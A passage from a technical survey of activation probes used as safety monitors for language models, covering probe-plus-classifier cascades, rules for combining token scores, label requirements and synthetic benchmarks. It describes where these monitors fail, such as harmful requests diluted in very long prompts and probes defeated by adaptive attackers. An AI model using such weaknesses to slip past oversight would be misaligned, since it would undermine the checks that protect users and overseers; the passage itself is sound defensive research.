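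The median works as a cut-off in this test because half of the texts are high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where few messages are dangerous, the median message would be plainly harmless, so checking it again would be pointless. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend the rule for real use.

Kramár and colleagues use the probe's classification when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and send the cases in between to the language model. To choose the thresholds, they start by assuming that the language model classifies every case. They then reassign cases to the probe from both ends of its score range, beginning with those that add the least error for each language-model call avoided. The error can fall at first, because the probe correctly classifies some cases that the language model gets wrong.

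With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. At its most accurate setting, it sent Flash 8% of cases according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another. The error bars overlap, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test results, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy. Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning.

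### Anthropic's system in production

Cunningham and colleagues use one threshold. If an exchange scores below it, the system lets it through. If it scores above, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores (before their conversion to probabilities):

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The cascade misses any attack that the probe scores below the threshold, because the classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe passes on. The threshold therefore has to be so low that the probe also passes on many harmless exchanges. This is acceptable because a false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

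The researchers tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial that normally records a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. So about one in 110 flagged exchanges would have been refused.

The table compares this system with its three predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight target questions.

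| System | Relative compute | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest improvement is in the amount of computation needed. Anthropic's announcement, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that the probe cascade adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the company's first published version. It also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% in the first version to 0.05%, but the two systems immediately before the probe cascade refused slightly less traffic than it does.

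The probe cascade had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are too small to show that it is safer than the cascade of two language models. If both were equally vulnerable, 198,000 attempts on the probe cascade would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a nearly even chance of finding at most one. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards for testers changed between rounds.

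Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's output more easily than its activations. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious, citing earlier work in which targeted attacks defeated linear probes, though the attackers often had access to the model's internals, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Kramár and colleagues found that their own methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

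Google and Anthropic have nonetheless deployed probes. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also use a probe to screen all traffic and a trained language-model classifier to check what the probe flags. In July 2026, Anthropic said Opus 5's safeguards matched those of Claude Fable 5 except in what security work they permit, so Fable 5 presumably uses the same design.

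## How do scores for single tokens become a verdict on a whole text?

A detector combines its token scores with a fixed or learned rule, such as taking the average or the highest score. The best rule depends on how long the text is and how much of it shows the concept. Averages work well on short texts that show the concept throughout, but they can miss a harmful request buried in a long prompt. Taking the highest score catches the buried request, but one misleading word can make the detector flag a harmless text. Averaging over short stretches and taking the highest average is a compromise that did well on Google's longest prompts.

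### Rules for combining token scores

A linear detector produces 1,000 scores for a 1,000-token message, but a "harmful" label applies to the whole message and doesn't show which tokens made it harmful.

Let $s_i = w \cdot h_i$ be the score of token *i* in a text of *n* tokens, and let *S* be the score of the text. McKenzie and colleagues compare the first six of these rules, and Kramár and colleagues also test the last one:

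- Mean: $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$
- Maximum: $S = \max_i s_i$
- Last token: $S = s_n$
- Softmax-weighted mean: $S = \sum_i a_i s_i$, with weights $a_i = e^{s_i/\varphi} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\varphi}$
- Learned attention: $S = \sum_i a_i s_i$, with weights $a_i = e^{q \cdot h_i} / \sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}$
- Maximum of rolling means: $S = \max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$
- Exponential moving average (EMA): $m_i = \alpha s_i + (1-\alpha)\,m_{i-1}$, starting from $m_0 = 0$, with $S = \max_i m_i$

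The softmax-weighted mean gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. It approaches the maximum score as the temperature φ approaches zero, and the unweighted mean as φ becomes very large.

Learned attention uses a second trained vector, *q*, to weight tokens, so a token can get a large weight without a high score. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, "jammer" scored high for being high-stakes, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

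Some researchers combine the tokens' activations before scoring them. For a linear detector, scoring the average activation gives the same result as averaging the token scores, because each score is a dot product. Taking the maximum before scoring can change the result. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* takes the largest value of each entry across all tokens, so two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 1). If the detector's vector *w* is (1, 1), each token scores 1, but the combined activation scores 2.

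### How a stray token changes the ranking

Suppose a harmful text has 1,000 tokens, of which ten score 5 and the rest score 0. Its mean score is 0.05 and its maximum is 5. A harmless text of the same length has one token that scores 6, perhaps the word "emergency", and the rest score 0. Neither text ends with a high-scoring token. The table shows the results for both texts, with φ = 1, a window of ten tokens and α = 0.5.

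| Rule | Harmful, ten tokens in a row | Harmful, ten tokens far apart | Harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| EMA | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3 |

The maximum ranks the harmless text above the harmful one, and the last token's score doesn't distinguish them. Rolling means and the EMA rank them correctly only if the ten tokens are close together. Learned attention isn't in the table because its result depends on *q*.

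The mean ranks these texts correctly, but only because all the other tokens score exactly 0. If the tokens of another harmless text averaged 0.1, that text would score twice as high as the harmful one. The softmax-weighted mean does better in this example, but it also falls as a text gets longer. If the ten tokens were in a million-token prompt, it would drop from 3.0 to 0.007.

### Which rule did AxBench use?

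AxBench probably used the maximum token score as the score for the whole text. In the March 2025 revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues specify the maximum in the method section but the mean in the results section. The instructions they published with their code don't give a rule.

Later work suggests that AxBench scores a text by its highest-scoring token. Rumbelow followed the benchmark's evaluation procedure and scored texts this way, and Sadeghi and Becker describe it as AxBench's scoring method. Wu and colleagues also used the maximum when they selected units for SAE-A.

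Whether a text's score is the maximum or the mean of its token scores could affect the ranking of methods. The maximum suits ReFT-r1, which needs only a few high-scoring tokens, while the mean suits the linear probe, which uses a label for each token.

### Comparisons on shorter texts

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe with each of the first six rules to detect high-stakes conversations, using a window of 40 tokens for rolling means and a temperature of 5 for the softmax. Their texts were at most about 4,000 tokens long. Learned attention, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean did best and differed little from one another. The last-token rule consistently did poorly. The maximum and rolling means did nearly as well as these three on one set of medical dialogues, but not in general.

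McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, and that only the three best rules use all of them. They suspect that the medical dialogues were an exception because particular words were enough to reveal the stakes. The need to use every token can't fully explain the last token's poor results, since its activation can draw on everything before it. The model could have gathered the relevant information there, but it had no particular reason to do so for this concept.

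Even the learned attention probe could miss a harmful request in a harmless setting. Its score fell when a request for help harassing people followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules for combining token activations on 17 concepts and three models, using 37,693 passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long. It combined the activations first and then trained a logistic regression on the result. A rule based on windows of tokens had the highest average AUROC, 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The plain mean was also among the leading rules on all three models.

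The average gap is small, but on six concepts of medium difficulty, including toxicity and frustration, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 AUROC. These gains account for nearly all of the average gap, so the two rules must have done about equally well overall on the other eleven concepts. Many of those eleven were either so easy that nearly every rule succeeded or so hard that every rule was near chance. Agarwal also found that changing how the concept direction was built shifted AUROC by 0.15, about ten times the average gap between the best rule and the last token.

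The best rule can also vary between closely related tasks. In the company-report study, the last token worked best for environmental content, while the largest value of each entry worked best for social and governance content. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* suggests that the environmental task was easy enough for the last token to summarise the sentence, while the harder tasks depended on a few strong signals.

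### Training has to suit the rule

Taking the maximum token score may work poorly because of how the detector was trained. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions to last-token activations and then used them to score every token. Taking the maximum lowered AUROC in all six combinations of model and concept, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. But they did not fit directions to all the tokens, so their result shows only that a direction fitted to the last token works poorly on other tokens.

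*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tests this more directly, on hallucination detection. The maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings when the rule combined raw activations and a small neural network classified the result. It did better in all twelve when the network processed each token before the rule combined the outputs.

For trivia questions answered by LLaMA-3.3-70B, this change raised the result for the maximum from 0.880 to 0.937 but barely affected the result for the mean, which went from 0.913 to 0.911. Taking the maximum seems to require token features trained for this purpose. Taking the largest value of each raw entry can combine values from different tokens, so the network loses the information about which values occurred together.

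### Harmful requests in very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested a case that is much harder for averages, in which harmful cybersecurity requests came before, after or within large amounts of computer code. Their harmless long prompts were built in a similar way and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where marked in the table, the probes were trained only on short prompts.

| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False positives, long ordinary prompts |
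|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Linear, EMA | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean and attention probes were not much worse than the others on short attacks, but they failed almost completely on long ones, because harmless code diluted the evidence. Kramár and colleagues mention this dilution, but they also say the attention probe has a problem with "overtriggering on long contexts". Dilution fits their figures better, since the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts.

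The rolling attention probe, which they selected for further experiments, uses attention weights within a window and keeps the highest window score. With the default window of ten tokens, one of its heads computes

$$S = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token *j* and $a_j$ its attention weight. A head is a separate pair of learned vectors for scores and weights, and the probe has ten. Code outside the window can't dilute a harmful request, and a stray token has to compete with its neighbours for weight. If that token gets nearly all the weight in its window, though, the rule behaves much like the maximum.

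MultiMax takes the highest token score for each head and adds these maxima together:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_i \,(v_k \cdot y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the activation after a small neural network has processed it, and $v_k$ is the vector for head *k*. This rule caught almost all long attacks, but it also flagged many harmless prompts. Adding tokens can raise a maximum but never lower it, so longer prompts are more likely to cause false alarms. Kramár and colleagues had also set the thresholds using short prompts. Some of the errors may therefore come from thresholds that were too low for long prompts, rather than from a failure to score long attacks above long harmless prompts.

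Maximum-based rules also produced false alarms in conversations. The EMA probe, which scores a text by its highest running average, flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn discussions of cybersecurity, compared with 11% for the rolling attention probe.

Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes performed very well on public datasets where the training and test texts were similar. This fits McKenzie and colleagues' results and suggests that an average with learned weights is a reasonable choice unless the texts are much longer than those used in training.

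### Why the highest-scoring tokens can be the most reliable

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses images and texts in which people marked the parts that show a concept. It compares tokens inside those parts with tokens from examples without the concept. For the materials and surfaces in one image dataset, only about 40% of the marked tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the tokens without the concept, even at the best layer. Most marked tokens therefore had scores similar to those of tokens without the concept, but most images with the concept had at least one token that clearly stood out.

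They call these high-scoring tokens SuperActivators and predict that a concept is present if an example contains at least one. This is the same as checking whether the example's highest token score passes a threshold. They chose the threshold and layer for each concept on validation data, and did the same for the competing rules.

With Llama 3.2 11B on argumentative essays, using the highest token score as the score for the whole text gave an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the mean score and 0.42 for the last token's score. On a dataset about emotions, the same three methods gave 0.45, 0.28 and 0.21. Asking the model directly gave 0.29 on the essays and 0.25 on emotions.

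To find out how few tokens carry the reliable evidence, Goldberg and colleagues still scored each text by its highest-scoring token but varied the threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10% of tokens inside the marked parts were above the threshold. A lower threshold included more tokens that belonged to the concept, but it also let in too many high-scoring tokens from examples without the concept. The exception was SAE features, which worked about equally well over a wide range of thresholds. Goldberg and colleagues think this is because SAE training already makes the scores sparse.

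They also offer a theory of how the gap arises. An attention head can read a concept direction and write back along the same direction. In their simplified model, such a head changes a token's score to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j a_{ij}s_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

where λ and γ measure how strongly the head writes and reads the concept. A token with a high score pays more attention to other tokens with high scores, so it gains more.

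Suppose that λ and γ are both 1, one token scores 2, one scores 1, and 98 score 0. After one step, the scores are about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two tokens has grown from 1 to 1.57, while the gap between the second token and the rest has grown only from 1 to 1.13. If the process continues long enough, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high scores shrink. The theory doesn't explain why some tokens score higher to begin with.

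The maximum does relatively better in these results than in McKenzie and colleagues', probably because the tasks differ. A person can mark the sentence in an essay that states a claim, but whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on how its parts fit together, so there may be no single token that is good evidence.

### Training a detector to judge unfinished text

A company that wants to stop a harmful answer before the model finishes it needs a score at every token, but the training labels describe complete exchanges. A harmful and a harmless exchange can begin in the same way. If the two outcomes are equally common and the detector learns to predict the final label at every token, it will give the shared opening a 50% probability of being harmful, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

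Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by changing how much each position counts in training. They first average the probe's scores over the latest *M* = 16 tokens, so that one stray token has less effect. If $z_t$ is the score at token *t*, the smoothed score is

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They then weight the loss at each position by a softmax over the smoothed scores:

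$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the usual cross-entropy loss between the label of the exchange and the prediction at token *t*. The temperature τ is set to 1 and plays the same role as φ earlier.

In a harmful exchange with two positions, a harmless opening might score −3 and a harmful continuation 3. Their losses are 3.05 and 0.05, so an ordinary average would be 1.55, nearly all of it from the opening. With the softmax weights, the opening counts for only 0.25% and the average falls to 0.06, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless.

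If the whole exchange were harmless and had the same two scores, the high score would be a false alarm. It would get almost all the weight, and the loss would be 3.04. A loss this high makes sense because one false alarm is enough to interrupt a harmless answer.

Cunningham and colleagues use the softmax to weight the losses during training, whereas McKenzie and colleagues use it to combine predictions into one verdict. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) wrongly describes Cunningham and colleagues' method as a softmax-weighted way of combining windows. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

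When the probe is in use, they replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average (EMA), which requires storing only one number between tokens. In their evaluation, an attack counts as stopped if the score crosses the threshold at any point. The verdict therefore depends on the highest smoothed score, and a longer answer gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

### What token-level labels would add

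Labels for individual tokens would help to separate two kinds of failure. If a detector misses a harmful request in a long prompt, it may have given the request low scores, or the rule for combining scores may have let thousands of other scores outweigh the request's high ones. These failures need different fixes, but an error rate for whole texts doesn't distinguish them. Kramár and colleagues inserted the requests into the code themselves, so they could get token labels for this test with almost no extra work.

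Token labels would also improve training. AxBench's probe has to treat every token of a positive text as positive, and Cunningham and colleagues use weighting to guess which tokens should get the label. With token labels, a probe could learn from the relevant words directly, as Goodfire's did for names and addresses. Researchers could also check whether a detector responds to the right part of a text. Goldberg and colleagues did this and found that maps based on the highest-scoring tokens generally matched the labeled parts better than maps based on the overall concept direction.

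Token labels suit some concepts much better than others. A phone number has a clear beginning and end, but annotators could reasonably disagree about which words make a conversation high-stakes. Annotators also read the whole text before labeling it, but a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The bank was muddy after the river flooded", an annotator would mark "bank" as part of a landscape, but its activation can't reflect "muddy" or "river", which come later.

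## How many labelled examples does each method need?

Ten or twenty pairs of labelled texts are enough for some concepts, while others need thousands. The number depends much more on the concept than on whether the method is difference in means or a well-regularised linear probe. These two methods do about equally well when there are few labels. Probes with more weights usually need more labels before they outperform simpler ones. Prompting needs no labels for training, but researchers often use some to choose the prompt and the threshold.

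### Why few examples are hard in thousands of dimensions

Suppose the activations of each class form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of *d* directions, and the centres of the two clouds are a distance *D* apart. A researcher labels *n* texts, half from each class, and subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other.

Both averages are slightly off in every direction. Averaging *n*/2 activations leaves an error with variance 2/*n* in each direction, and subtracting the two averages doubles it to 4/*n*. Over *d* directions, the squared errors add up to about 4*d*/*n*. The true difference has a squared length of *D*², so the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about

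$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + 4d/n}}$$

When the estimated direction scores new texts, the two classes' average scores are *D* cos θ apart. The gap between a random positive's score and a random negative's score has a standard deviation of √2, so

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table uses *d* = 2,304, the length of an activation in Gemma 2 2B. AxBench trained its detectors on 144 texts per concept.

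| Distance *D* | 16 examples | 144 examples | 1,024 examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The problem can't be seen in the training texts. With *D* = 4 and 16 examples, the averages of the two classes are about 24 apart along the estimated direction, almost entirely because of noise, so the classes look perfectly separated. For new texts, the averages are only 0.66 apart.

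Subtle concepts require especially many labelled examples. When noise dominates, *D* cos θ is roughly *D*²√*n* / (2√*d*), so if *D* is halved, the researcher needs 16 times as many examples for the same AUROC. In a space with few dimensions, four times as many would be enough. *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data* (2010) derives the same relationship for classifiers that compare a case with each group's average.

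Ignoring most of the dimensions would help if the researcher knew which ones to keep. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) describes a simulation with 100 examples and 1,000 features, in which a classifier separated two classes well using only two features. Features beyond the first ten added only noise, and with 200 features the noise outweighed the signal. SAE probes are meant to pick out the useful features, but in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests they brought no average gain when labels were scarce.

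### Real activations are not round clouds

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the effective number of noisy directions can be far below *d*. A learning curve from Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues' *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gives an idea of how far. To detect violations of regulations, they computed a difference in means for each of 20 areas, such as data protection and health privacy, from pairs of compliant and violating texts. With Llama 3.2 1B, whose activations have 2,048 entries, the average AUROC was 0.888 with two pairs, 0.939 with ten, 0.947 with twenty and 0.952 with all the training pairs.

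The idealised model can't produce this curve with *d* = 2,048, because a distance large enough to give 0.888 from four texts would give almost perfect detection from forty. But with *d* = 5 and *D* = 2.35, the formula gives 0.886, 0.937 and 0.944, so the noise behaved as if it were spread over about five directions. The estimate is rough, partly because the researchers used extra labels to choose the layer.

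The idealised model also assumes that all positive texts belong to one cloud. If a concept comes in several kinds, the training set may need examples of each. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B, where the half-gain size is the number of examples needed to get half of the eventual improvement.

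| Concept | Examples until gains level off | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Half-gain size, one kind alone | AUROC on the other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 110–170 | 22 | 7 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | Mostly 110–350 | 22 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Instruction followed | 350 or more | 164 | 11 | 0.80 |

Probes needed about the same number of examples to learn each kind of conversation for all three concepts. The concepts differed in how much learning one kind helped with the others. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without good reason, contradicting a document the user supplied or embellishing a text, and a probe that recognises one of these failures may miss another. The model that wrote the training conversations mattered much less than the concept.

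These counts leave out the labels Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training each probe, which came from a separate set of 290 to 1,908 conversations. Someone with only 80 labels in total might therefore do worse than the curves suggest.

Sadhu and colleagues' results also suggest that coverage matters. They tested a difference in means on text from sources missing from its training data. Ten pairs from all the other sources combined gave an average AUROC of 0.556, while ten pairs from each of those sources, about 100 in total, gave 0.707. The larger set had more examples as well as better coverage, but ten pairs had been plenty when the training and test texts came from the same area of regulation.

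### Does difference in means win with few examples?

Difference in means has no penalty to tune and no optimiser that can overfit, so it might seem the safer choice when labels are scarce. But a logistic regression with a strong enough penalty finds nearly the same direction. Suppose training minimises the cross-entropy loss *L* plus a penalty (λ/2)‖*w*‖². At the minimum, the slopes of the two terms cancel:

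$$w = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla L(w)$$

A large λ keeps *w* close to zero, so the probe gives every text a probability of about one half if the classes are balanced. The slope of the loss is then minus a quarter of the difference between the averages, which gives

$$w \approx \frac{1}{4\lambda}\left(\bar h^+ - \bar h^-\right)$$

This is the DiffMean direction with a different length, and length doesn't affect AUROC. Weakening the penalty lets the probe adjust for how the entries vary together, as in the covariance correction. A probe with a well-chosen penalty should therefore match DiffMean when labels are scarce and outperform it once there are enough labels to estimate that variation. It can still do worse if the penalty is too weak, or if the variation it corrects for differs in the test texts.

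Sadhu and colleagues compared DiffMean with a regularised logistic probe using 2 to 200 labelled pairs. Their detector, the Internal Compliance Score, is DiffMean applied to the last token at one layer, with the vector scaled to unit length. The probe matched or beat it at every size. With ten pairs, the probe did at least as well in 15 of the 20 areas and was 0.003 AUROC better on average.

Difference in means had no advantage in accuracy even with two pairs, but it was only slightly less accurate, so the choice hardly matters. Adding a covariance correction to difference in means was much riskier. One version failed badly with two pairs, which isn't surprising, since a covariance matrix for 2,048 entries has about two million distinct numbers to estimate. These results come from one kind of task. Deleting the regulation from the texts didn't make detection worse, so the detectors may have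 learned something other than compliance.

The method also used labels beyond the ten pairs. Sadhu and colleagues set aside a fifth of each area's pairs to choose the layer and another fifth to choose the threshold, roughly 15 to 100 pairs each time. Searching for a good layer can make a useless direction look informative. Random directions that went through the same search averaged 0.71 instead of 0.5, which makes the 0.888 from two pairs less impressive.

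Difference in means beats logistic regression in one recent comparison, but apparently for another reason. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests both methods on medical questions written in several styles, using the layer that worked best on textbook questions. The two methods scored nearly the same except on clinical notes, where difference in means was better for all four models, by 0.070 AUROC on average. This fits Marks and Tegmark's explanation, since the tilt that helps logistic regression on its training data can hurt it on other texts.

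### A handful of positives and thousands of negatives

A company looking for rare misbehaviour by a model may have thousands of ordinary conversations but only a few confirmed cases. With unequal classes, the 4/*n* in the formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{n^+} + \frac{1}{n^-}$$

The noise variance is proportional to 1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋, where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. This sum is 0.4 with five examples of each class, and just over 0.2 with five positives and 1,750 negatives. Starting from a balanced set, extra negatives can therefore at most halve the noise variance, which is the same reduction as doubling both classes. In the idealised model with *D* = 4 and *d* = 2,304, going from five negatives to 1,750 would raise AUROC from 0.64 to 0.70.

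Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that extra negative examples helped mainly when there were few positives. They trained probes to detect spam emails from Gemma 2 9B's activations, with 1,750 negatives, and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B's activations, with 340. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives instead of a balanced set raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

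The figures are averages over the five probes with the highest AUROCs, so they may slightly overstate the benefit. The benefit also didn't clearly carry over when the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages. With 1 to 10 positive examples, AUROC rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a false positive rate of 1% fell by 0.031.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Making the set 10 or 20 times larger hurt performance, especially when they started with very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, and the probes probably began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

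Adding too many generated emails was most harmful to a detector that compares each text with the average positive and the average negative. A batch of near-copies can pull an average towards itself. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't test difference in means, but it uses the same kind of averages, so it probably has the same weakness. SAE probes kept improving even with 20 times as many positives.

Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. This held broadly across Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters, though not with every increase in size. On text messages, probes on the 1.7B model sometimes beat those on the 4B model.

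Spam is an easy concept for these models, and the researchers made it easier by keeping only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. The model's own answers would therefore be perfect on the spam test. The study shows that a few positive examples can train a good probe, but it can't show whether training one is better than asking the model.

### Harder concepts, larger models and larger probes

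Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured learning curves on much harder data. Each positive text has a matching negative that differs only in the words that decide the label. For example, one true statement says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and its false counterpart replaces "Army" with "Marine Corps". Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models, using from 32 to a million labels. On true and false statements, every Qwen2.5 model's probe was near chance with the fewest labels, whereas probes on several public safety datasets were already close to perfect with 32.

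Their measure of error is 1 − AUROC, which starts at 0.5 and falls towards a floor *F* as labels accumulate. For a model with *N* billion parameters and *n* labels, they fit

$$E = F + (0.5 - F)\,\frac{B}{B + n\sqrt{N}}, \qquad F = A N^{-\alpha}$$

For true and false statements with the Qwen2.5 models, *A* is 0.15, α is 0.22 and *B* is 3,400. The formula predicts that 1,000 labels give an AUROC of about 0.56 for the 0.5B model and 0.82 for the 72B model. Its typical error is 0.03, so it is only a rough guide. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the 0.5B model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, and the 72B model needed 240.

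The model's family matters as well as its size. *B* was only 400 for the newer Qwen3.5 family, so a Qwen3.5 model would need about an eighth as many labels as a Qwen2.5 model of the same size to get equally far towards its floor.

The formula describes a probe that reads every layer, following the design of Cunningham and colleagues. On a 7B model, this probe has 100,352 weights, while a logistic regression on the last token's activations at one layer has 3,584. The smaller probe needed fewer labels to get close to its best performance, but the larger one performed better when labels were plentiful.

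McKenzie and colleagues found a similar trade-off when detecting high-stakes conversations. The mean probe, which averages token scores, did best on small training sets, while the learned-attention and softmax-weighted probes reached the highest AUROCs but needed more data to do so. The softmax probe has no more weights than the mean probe, so extra weights can't fully explain the difference. Its direction also determines which tokens count most, so a poorly estimated direction may do more harm. The probes needed about as many labels as fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B and fewer than fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B.

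Labelled examples are particularly valuable when they come from the same sources as the texts the detector will be used on. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages, then trained them further on texts from the same sources as the test sets. As few as 32 of these texts, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUROC, and with more, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The synthetic messages helped most when the new texts were scarce, but they were still useful with 256. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra training, so it isn't clear whether probes benefit from it more than those models would.

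### How many labels does prompting use?

A prompted judge can work without labelled examples, but a probe needs them for training. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, probes trained on about 100 labelled examples matched the accuracy of the same model's own answers in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and topic. With 250 examples, they matched it in 11. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models.

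| Topic | 100 labels | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | Own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.911 | 0.928 | 0.937 | 0.944 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.865 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.902 | 0.818 |
| Governance | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.868 | 0.805 |

The probes benefited from more than the 100 labels. The researchers used 500 validation sentences to choose how to combine tokens, and all 2,000 sentences to compare prompts for the probes. They set the threshold for the model's own answers without labels, which put some of those answers at a disadvantage.

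Setting a threshold can take very few labels. Sadhu and colleagues set thresholds for several guard models using ten labelled pairs each. The F1 of Qwen3Guard, an 8B guard model, rose from 0.16 to 0.80, because its original threshold had missed most violations. The F1 of a prompted 8B judge did not improve, going from 0.83 to 0.82. Difference in means had a lower AUROC than the judge's 0.901 with two training pairs and a higher one with ten, not counting the labels used to choose the layer.

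Choosing a prompt can take more labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues chose among four prompt templates using development sets with 1,908 labelled texts in total. Far fewer might have been enough to reject a bad template, but not to tell two good ones apart, because an accuracy of 90% measured on 100 labelled texts has a standard error of three percentage points.

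## Do test sets written by language models reward the wrong cues?

Some test sets written by language models probably do reward the wrong cues. In AxBench, one model wrote every text that contains the concept and another wrote most of the texts that don't, so a trained detector could score well partly by recognising which model wrote a text. On several other benchmarks, a classifier that only counts words does as well as a probe. Probes clearly beat text-only classifiers on prompts designed to make keywords useless, but their lead shrinks on prompts that other people wrote.

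### Why researchers generate test texts

Ordinary text doesn't come with labels for concepts like "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". A language model can write examples of any concept that someone can describe, and the requested concept serves as the label. Generating many examples is also cheap. Besides the 500 concepts per layer in their ranking, Wu and colleagues generated training texts for about 16,000 concepts for each of the two Gemma models. At the price they report, the roughly 1.1 million texts for each model cost less than $70.

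Asking a language model to include a concept in a text can also change the text's length, format, tone and coherence, and a detector can learn any of these differences instead of the concept.

### Could a detector do well on AxBench by recognising the author?

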